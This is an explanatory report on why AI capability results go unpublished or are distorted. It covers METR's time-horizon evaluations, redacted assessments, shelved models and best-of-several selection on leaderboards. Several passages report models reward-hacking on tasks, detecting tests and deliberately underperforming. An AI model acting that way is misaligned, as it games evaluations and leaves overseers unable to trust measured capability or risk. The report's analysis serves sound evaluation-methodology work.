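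Most of the reasons are practical or scientific, and they are easier to understand after following one evaluation from start to finish.

### From access to a time horizon

METR begins by getting the model running and learning how it behaves. For an unreleased model, staff have to set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar API. For an open model, they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps none of the data, because most of METR's tasks are private.

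Staff then work on elicitation using the dev set. They choose a scaffold, such as the simple research scaffold ReAct or a commercial one like Claude Code or Codex, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. If METR instead tried several scaffolds on the test tasks and kept the best result, the published figure would partly reflect luck.

METR then runs each task six times, with a limit on tokens and time. Its figure of about 1,000 runs fits the old suite of 170 tasks, which would need 1,020. Six runs on each of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite would total 1,368.

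Breakdowns and faulty tasks often force restarts, so computing takes longer than the planned day. METR staff then check whether the model had enough tokens to finish and whether it engaged in reward hacking, or exploiting the scoring to get a good score instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary before METR fits the curve.

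All this takes at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't break that time down, but human review could easily fill much of it. If the checks flag 100 of 1,000 runs and two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every flagged run, review takes 50 hours, on top of the time for access, elicitation and restarts. Review also depends on what the developer shares. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning, where a plan to cheat may be easier to spot than in the model's actions.

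### Broken runs and cheating

Discarding broken runs can change an evaluation's result. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks and would succeed in 50 of them if nothing broke. Failing attempts tend to run longer, so crashes hit ten of them and only two of the attempts that would have succeeded. If the evaluator counts crashes as failures, the success rate is 48%. If it discards them, the rate is 48 out of 88, or 55%. Repeating the 12 crashed attempts would give 54% on average, which is slightly closer to the true 50% than discarding them but takes more time.

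Cheating is harder to deal with, because the model may cheat again when the run is repeated. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which solves 90% of one-hour tasks and attempts five 16-hour tasks, solves two of the five honestly, cheats on two and fails one. Its success rate on the 16-hour tasks is 80% if the cheating attempts count as successes and 40% if they count as failures.

| Treatment of the two cheating runs | Success rate at 16 hours | 50% time horizon |
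|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 2 of 5 | About 10 hours |
| Leave them out | 2 of 3 | About 57 hours |
| Count them as successes | 4 of 5 | About 1,800 hours |

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures makes the most sense, since the model didn't do the work. But this can be too harsh, because the model might have taken a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Leaving these runs out assumes the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, but models may cheat most when they are stuck.

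GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The second figure is about 24 times the first, which equals more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The higher figure is also far above 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

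The ECI can be used to check roughly which figure is closer. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162, 12 points above GPT-5. If the time horizon doubles every 5 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's should be about 5.3 times GPT-5's. That is 12 hours using GPT-5's figure from METR's old suite and 19 hours using the one from the new suite, both much closer to 11.3 hours than to 270.

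The same issue had come up on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4, which METR added to its page in April. According to gentic.news, its horizon was about 5.7 hours with reward hacks counted as failures and about 13 hours with them counted as successes. Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, so which model was ahead depended on the scoring rule. Still, this roughly twofold difference is small compared with Opus 4.6's confidence interval, which spans a 12-fold range. That is probably why METR could be more comfortable endorsing a figure for GPT-5.4 than one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

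A model can also perform below its ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested, and that capable ones may adjust their performance in response. METR has improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. Underperformance is probably harder to catch, since a deliberate failure can look just like an accidental one.

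### METR's policy and the models without figures

METR's rule is to publish only estimates it can stand behind, and only for public models, even when it tests a model out of curiosity. It warns that it may publish long after starting the work and may skip some releases entirely.

METR's August 2026 list of models without time horizons named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, but omitted Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which METR had tested in June. METR had also published two evaluations that didn't lead to an entry on the chart. Because the update log had no new model after 8 May, a reader could have thought METR had stopped work.

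Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, according to the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week. The November update is therefore a better place than the August page to start checking whether METR has measured a particular model.

Gaps in METR's data also carry over to other sites. Epoch AI's page *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures from METR, so a model that METR hasn't measured is missing there too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* does warn readers that its table lacks every newer frontier model. Readers who find a model missing from all three sites may think that three organizations each decided to leave it out, when only METR did.

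### How long the published figures took

METR's update log and the developers' release dates give the delay for each model that got a figure. The table covers ten of these models.

| Model | Released | Added by METR | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 45 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
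| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |

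METR must have started testing o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the public could use them, because an evaluation that takes at least a week can't finish on release day unless it starts earlier. The log lists GPT-5 a day before its release, so its dates may be off by a day or so, but an error that small doesn't change the conclusion.

The delays for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are about what we'd expect if METR started testing each model at its release and had few problems. The results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 took much longer. Both came out within a week of METR's new task suite, released on 29 January, so the change of suite may have delayed them.

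Google and Anthropic released Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 less than a week apart, but for more than six weeks METR's chart included Opus 4.5 but not Gemini 3 Pro. A reader who checked it in January might have assumed that Gemini 3 Pro wasn't good enough to include.

These delays are short by academic standards. Gabashvili found a median model age of 474 days in published comparisons. Even METR's 77 days is only about 3 ECI points of progress at 14 points a year. But the table makes METR look faster than it is, because models are left out until they have a figure. Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 still had no figure in August, so their delays aren't counted.

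### When the tasks run out

By the spring of 2026, METR was short of difficult tasks as well as staff time. Cotra wrote in March that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The five it never solved left very little room for measuring a better model. She expected her colleagues to struggle to write similar new tasks that could keep up with AI agents through the end of the year.

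For its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR chose 38 tasks to quickly find an upper bound, meaning a level of difficulty that the model clearly couldn't handle. It didn't find one, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks that were ready to use. The runs were useful evidence that Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but they didn't produce a time horizon.

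METR's later evaluations relied less on running many tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from information supplied by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had 10 business days and used five tasks. A full time-horizon evaluation could have taken all 10 days even if it went smoothly.

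METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 included Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A test like this suits strong models because a faster result is nearly always possible, whereas a model can't improve on a pass-or-fail task it has already solved. METR relied mainly on this test and on information from Anthropic when it judged Mythos 5.2 to be well ahead of Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. However, nobody can convert a training speed into a time horizon, so METR can know quite a lot about a model without having a point for it on the older time-horizon chart, its best-known graph.

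### Epoch AI's rules

Epoch AI's rules for coverage depend much less on judgment. To keep ECI scores stable and fair, Epoch AI requires a model to have results on at least four benchmarks before it receives one. With a single benchmark, a model that happened to be good at that test would look good in general. If the errors on different benchmarks are independent and about the same size, averaging four results halves the error.

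A model without an ECI score may be too new or too obscure to have the four results a score requires. Epoch AI says that if readers can't find a model, it is most likely still trying to get more scores for that model.

When Epoch AI runs benchmarks itself, it gives priority to leading releases from the main developers. It is also interested in the best open models, models from outside the US and models with known training compute. It tests the chat version of a model and skips the base version, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. It reports only on models it can run, which excludes those that companies keep for internal use.

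Epoch AI can publish much faster than METR. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) promised that Epoch AI would publish many results on the day of a model's release. This is possible because software can mark a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond. Sixteen runs of its 198 questions produce 3,168 answers, but each is a single letter, and the model has no files or test programs to tamper with. METR's roughly 1,000 runs can each involve many steps, and the model might cheat at any of them.

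The two organisations also make their decisions at different points. Epoch AI can count a model's benchmarks without looking at the scores, and it reports its own runs regardless of the outcome. METR has to see an estimate before deciding whether to stand behind it.

Publishing every result means publishing some that are misleading. Epoch AI attributes three worse-than-guessing scores on GPQA Diamond to badly formatted answers, one from Yi-34B-Chat and two from small models made by the French company Mistral. A reader who saw only the scores might blame them on a lack of scientific knowledge. Epoch AI reduces this risk by publishing logs of each question, reply and score, so that anyone can see what went wrong. METR can't do the same for private tasks without revealing them, and Epoch AI has the same problem with FrontierMath, where it publishes logs only for the public questions.

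ARC Prize described the released o3's incomplete high-effort run but kept it off the leaderboard, so readers could see that the run existed and why it wasn't comparable with the others.

### What a missing score tells a reader

The best existing model is at least as capable as the best one evaluators have tested, so the highest published result is a lower bound on what AI can do, provided that the result is sound. The estimate for the top model could be too high, so for the early Claude Mythos Preview the safer lower bound is 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, rather than 16.

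The true best score might be higher than the best published one, and how much higher depends on which models are missing. Suppose five models are close to the frontier and an evaluator has time to test three. If it picks them at random, there is a 40% chance that it misses the best one. If it picks the three that look strongest in the developers' announcements, the chance is probably lower.

METR's recent gaps weren't random, and some had causes that made the best models more likely to be missing. METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended on how METR treated cheating in a suite that was already too easy. A weaker model would have been easier to measure because its horizon would have fallen in the range where METR had plenty of tasks. The chart could therefore understate the frontier, even if nobody intended it to. It also had no new points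 after 8 May to show whether progress was continuing, and that gap shouldn't be read as a slowdown.

But some weak models are missing too, including some older ones that METR didn't re-estimate on its new suite in January. A missing score would be evidence that a model is weak only if evaluators skipped weak models more often than strong ones, and METR has reasons to skip both. Other models are missing because their behavior interfered with testing, as Claude Fable 5's refusals did.

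So readers can tell very little about a model from a blank on METR's chart alone, and they are better off looking for the model on another scale. GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score of 162 was only 4 points below that of GPT-6 Astra, which led the index when Lee published the comparison. Poor capability therefore can't be the reason METR had no settled figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Can a quality standard bias the record?

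METR's standard protects readers from bad figures, but it could also make the published figures follow the expected trend more closely than the models do. Suppose an evaluator expects the next model to have a time horizon of about 12 hours. If the result is 12 hours, the evaluator publishes it after routine checks. If it is 4, staff search for bugs in the scaffold, and if it is 60, they search for cheating. Both searches may find real errors, but nobody looks as hard for errors that moved a result towards 12, so those errors remain in the published figures.

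METR's procedure gives some protection against this. METR checks the runs regardless of the final figure, and reviewers settle the scores before the analysis produces a time horizon. But reviewers can still see when a model succeeds on a very long task, and METR decides whether to endorse the estimate only after it has been produced. METR doesn't publish a numerical test for that decision, so outsiders can't check whether it treats surprising and expected results the same way.

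Expectations influence an evaluator's conclusions when the evidence is thin. METR listed background information about trends among its sources for Mythos 5, and concluded that the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. That is a sensible way to judge a model from 38 tasks, but the conclusion is weak evidence that the trend continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

Publishing every result as it comes in would be worse than holding some back. If METR had put 270 hours on its chart for GPT-5.6 Sol, the new record would have been about 17 times the old one, mostly because of runs in which the model cheated. A scaffold bug could cause the opposite error and make a dangerous model look harmless. Published errors are also hard to undo. METR corrected its estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 after 11 days, but other writers had already copied it.

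Even so, METR can publish a result with an explanation of its limits, rather than only a single figure or nothing. It had already done this in a different kind of study, on how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers had declined to take part, or had kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster. METR decided the method was no longer reliable, but it still reported its findings and explained that the true speed-up was likely larger than the raw data indicated.

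The evaluator did something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, publishing results under different scoring rules. Even the strictest figure, 11.3 hours, puts the model close to Opus 4.6. Readers could not have learned this from the chart if the evaluator had left the model off it.

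## Results withheld by agreement and models never released

An evaluator may be unable to publish a sound result, because companies that let outsiders test an unreleased model or study internal data usually keep some control over what the outsiders disclose. Some of these models are never released, so people who follow only released models may never learn how capable they were.

### From an access agreement to a public report

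Outside evaluators need a company's consent to test its unreleased models, so the two sides negotiate terms first. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on its agreements for a pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of that pilot. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

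In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement, in which a METR team gets access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. The two reports are compatible, because a company can give up control over an evaluator's conclusions and still remove much of the evidence for them, as Anthropic did three weeks later.

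### What METR's staff can't say

METR also has its own confidentiality rules, which it described in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", with details of unreleased models at the strictest end. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know which company's model it is, what the model can do and when the tests will take place. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows what it is, and they run the tests from a secret copy of METR's code.

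New METR staff practise answering difficult questions, because even a denial can reveal confidential information. Suppose METR has access to one of three unreleased models and a journalist asks about all three. If staff deny having two and decline to comment on the third, the journalist knows which one METR has. The safe course is to decline to comment on all three, so "no comment" from METR doesn't imply that it has tested a model.

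METR also tells staff to base comments about AI companies on public information alone. Staff may compare METR's published results for two models, but outside official communications they should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a certain capability. If they said this whenever they believed it, people would notice when they stopped. METR also warns them about public prediction markets, where a bet could reveal what they know. Readers therefore shouldn't treat a personal forecast from someone at METR as a hint about the latest internal models.

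### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic is the clearest case of an agreement leaving readers with a conclusion but little of the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied.

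The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said this confidential material could help rival developers speed up their work.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of this material was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

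Some redactions are less serious. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato said the public version of the report lacked details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of the missing material had affected METR's conclusions. Readers of a redacted report need to know whether its conclusions depend on what was removed, and METR was able to tell them for both reports.

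Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a public version can leave out without being false. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". From that wording, a reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

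The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed that threshold already.

### Weighing a conclusion without its evidence

METR's assessment contains several conclusions, and the public evidence supports some of them better than others.

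| Conclusion | What readers can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Growth in benchmark scores, at 1.9 times the earlier rate | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | METR's subjective estimate and some comments from staff | Some of the evidence METR used to compare explanations |
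| No bottleneck is clearly about to stop the speed-up | The conclusion, as Mowshowitz summarises it | Details of the bottlenecks |

The first conclusion depends least on trust. The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI and has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate is about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also possible. A reader who ignored all the hidden evidence would therefore reach a similar estimate, but would also have to consider that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

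The 80% figure is harder to verify. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and outsiders can't check how METR weighed the explanations. The conclusion about bottlenecks is even harder to assess because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

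Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle these questions. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain.

They also have to judge the evaluator. METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough to oversee Anthropic, because some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

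METR's record is somewhat reassuring. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to have written that review. The review is less reassuring about November, however, because METR could explain its reasons publicly in the earlier review.

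Redactions also don't show what evidence the evaluator never received. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR had no conclusion on this to redact, so readers know about the missing check only because METR disclosed it.

Most people will see a much shorter version of the conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says at the start of its summary that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The summary gives no range, does not mention redactions, and does not state that METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

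### What government institutes publish

Government testers have similar limits, and national security is another reason for them to withhold results. The UK's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeps the details of its methods confidential so nobody can use them to manipulate its tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or security-related information.

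One of the results the AI Security Institute did publish came from a test of OpenAI's o1 before its release. The institute lists the report under 18 December 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI released the full model. The institute's US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), took part in the same test. In September 2025 CAISI also published a comparison of several DeepSeek models with American ones. It could do this without an access agreement because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

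The UK institute has since begun to combine its results. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* describes a report, based on two years of tests, that the government published to improve public understanding and inform policy. Combining many tests lets an institute describe the general direction of progress without a separate report on each model. However, readers no longer see the model snapshot and settings behind each result, which they need to compare it with others.

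Neither kind of publication gives readers a complete record, and the missing results may not be typical. A test result may be too sensitive to publish if the model succeeded in helping with a cyberattack, but is fairly safe to publish if it failed. By following its security rules, an institute could therefore publish results that make models look less dangerous than they are. Outsiders can't tell whether this effect exists or how large it is.

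### The public and the internal frontier

The public frontier consists of the best models that people can use, while the internal frontier also includes models that companies have built but not released. Every company's internal models are ahead of its products for at least a few weeks before a launch, but in the autumn of 2026 this gap became less routine.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The decision is not evidence that the model lacked capability. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public record goes from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2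 Astra.

Anthropic then paused general releases of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the pause will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. Smaller-scale research continues, so Anthropic can keep making progress while its public models stay the same.

Six days earlier, Axios had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. The employees are in a good position to know, but "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. If the best internal model were six months ahead of the best public one, it would lead by 9 or 10 ECI points at the recent pace of about 19 points a year, which is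 nearly two doublings of the time horizon. A two-month lead would be only about 3 points.

METR publishes time horizons only for public models. Suppose an evaluator with the same rule tests three models from one company, whose time horizons double every three months. If the company never releases the second, the evaluator's chart will show only the first and third.

| Model | Tested | Time horizon | Released | Appears on the chart |
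|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 10 hours | March | March |
| B | April | 20 hours | Never | Never |
| C | July | 40 hours | October | October |

From March to September, the highest figure on the chart is 10 hours, even though the evaluator measured 20 hours in April and 40 in July. A reader in September might think progress had stopped, and a reader in October would see a fourfold jump. If the company had shelved C as well, the chart would still show 10 hours at the end of the year. The evaluator has reported every public model correctly, but the chart reflects the company's release decisions as much as its technical progress.

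A rule like this also excludes the models that most concern people worried about safety. If a company holds a model back because it is too capable at cyberattacks, for example, the public record lacks one of the strongest results. The company can still use the model internally, including for research on its successor.

One remedy is to date models by when they become available inside the company. Brinsa explains that METR did this in its assessment of Anthropic, using the day a model became available to most employees. This puts shelved and released models on the same timeline. Another remedy is to report on companies at regular intervals instead of on models at launch. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report this way, so a model would still be included if the company shelved it. Even so, the report covering February and March came out in May, when the companies could already have had newer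 internal models.

### Secrecy, access and partial disclosure

Companies have real reasons to withhold evidence. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. His argument is partly commercial and partly about safety, since people who worry about the pace of AI have reason not to want the fastest company's methods made public.

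The other main reason is access, for which evaluators depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic could refuse individual requests even during the November assessment, and without the right to redact, it might have refused to share its internal metrics at all. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. That position is reasonable if the alternative was no report, but less convincing if Anthropic would have accepted narrower redactions, which only people in the negotiations could know.

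Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against secrecy because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so outsiders can't simply trust an evaluator to apply them. If the evidence is public, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice when an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly to a company. Companies can also learn from one another's safety work. Cotra points out that they mostly do this through publications, because legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately.

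Cotra and McCandlish agree that competitors read these reports closely, but they differ over what competitors would gain. A detailed account of how a company monitors its AI agents would mostly help others do the same, whereas an estimate of how much a new training method improved a model might help them build stronger models. The case for secrecy is much better for the second kind of evidence. Unfortunately, most evidence about how fast AI research is accelerating is of that kind, which may be why Anthropic removed so much of it.

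Cotra doesn't expect complete openness. METR investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader would interpret METR's report about as well as she does.

Several other compromises would give readers more than a bare conclusion. An evaluator can review the redactions, as METR did in 2025 when Anthropic let it read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report. A company can disclose a rounded number instead of a threshold that it hasn't quite reached, since "roughly two" would have revealed no more about Anthropic's methods than "not yet by a factor of 2". Redactions could also expire. A training detail that would help a rival today may be of little use to it in a year, but researchers could still use it to check the evaluator's judgment.

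Governments could see material that the public can't. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to read METR's full report. Congress's access to the evidence would then not depend on Anthropic's goodwill, but it would need technical help to interpret what it saw, and the public would still have to trust its judgment.

Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses the most radical proposal for ending most of the secrecy, a plan from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. Everyone could see and do roughly what any AI researcher can, including reading training code and running the same experiments. A company that did this alone would give its methods to its rivals, so the plan relies on an agreement between the two countries that covers every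 company.

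## Allowing for results chosen because they were good

Confidentiality agreements and release decisions can keep results unpublished whether they are good or bad. Developers also choose which of their own results to publish based on how good they are. If a developer tests ten variants of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to overstate how good the model is, even if every run was clean, the scoring was correct, and the score was reported accurately.

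### How much the best of ten gains

The contract benchmark has 500 questions, so a model that scores 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good variants, each of which would score 70% on an endless supply of similar questions. On these 500, some variants will score 72% or 73% by chance and others will score 67%, and the developer publishes the highest score.

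To find the expected excess, write each variant's score as μ + sε, where μ is the true score, s is the standard error and ε is the variant's luck, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best score is μ plus s times the largest ε. If Φ(x) is the chance that one ε falls below x, the chance that all k of them do is Φ(x)^k, provided they are independent. The average of the largest ε is therefore:

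E(k) = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. For ten variants E(k) is 1.54, so the best score is too high by 1.54 × 2.05, or about 3 points.

Variants of one model usually aren't independent, because they answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes. Each variant's luck therefore has a shared part and an individual part. The shared part raises or lowers all ten scores together, so it doesn't affect which variant scores highest, and it averages zero. Only the individual part adds to the expected excess, which becomes s × √(1 − ρ) × E(k) if every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the expected excess from ten variants to about 2.2 points.

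| Variants tested | E(k) | Gain if independent | Gain at correlation 0.5 | Gain at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of variants, so a reader can put a rough limit on it without knowing how many the developer tested. Here, 100 independent variants would add only about 5 points, and it would take about a million for luck alone to add 10 points on average. The gain is much larger on small benchmarks. On a test the size of FrontierMath's Tier 4, which has 41 private problems, the best of ten independent variants, each with a true score of 70%, would gain about 11 points.

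The published confidence interval doesn't allow for the developer having chosen the best of several results. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true score 5% of the time. If the developer puts the same interval around the best score from ten independent variants, it misses 22% of the time, and with 27 variants it misses about half the time.

Rerunning a single snapshot and keeping the best score has a similar effect, but only the randomness in the replies can raise the score. In Miller's worked example, that randomness accounts for two-thirds of the variance, so the correlation between runs is one-third. The best of ten runs would then gain about 82% as much as the best of ten independent variants.

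### The 27 private variants of Llama 4

The best-known case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their matches, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

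Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased variants on the leaderboard and publish a score for only one. From January to March 2025 they collected about 5,900 matches and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard before the release of Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. They also found ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic labs.

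The count of 27 shows that Meta could choose among many results, but not how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

To estimate the possible gain, they ran two small tests with Cohere's models. They first submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

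In a simulation where the true scores of a company's variants varied around 1200, picking the best of ten raised the score by about 100 points.

### The operators' reply

LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, objected to both the tests and the simulation. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives the scores of the identical copies as 1069 (plus or minus 27) and 1054 (plus or minus about 20). The difference therefore has a standard error of about 17 points, so a gap of 15 or 17 is what we'd expect from chance. That is consistent with Singh and colleagues' argument that a company can exploit chance by submitting the same model twice and keeping the higher score.

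The objection to the simulation is stronger. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends almost entirely on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. The best of ten variants is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives a gain of only 50 points from 20 variants, which requires a standard deviation of about 27, so the two gains can't come from the same assumption.

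| Source | Variants | Assumption about their true scores | Gain in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 10 | Vary | About 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 20 | Vary | 50 |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 50 | Vary, with a standard deviation of 20 | About 56 |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 50 | Identical | 17.7 |
| LMArena | 50 | Identical | About 11 |

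The last three rows assume 3,000 votes per variant, and the two sides' estimates for identical variants are closer than the table suggests. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues multiply this by √(2 ln 50), or 2.80, an approximation that is too high for a number as small as 50. The exact value of E(50) is 2.25, so the gain should be about 14 points, which is not far from LMArena's 11.

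Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether it is a problem to pick a variant that really is better. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, distinguishes this from picking a variant that was merely lucky, and treats helping companies find their best model as part of a benchmark's job.

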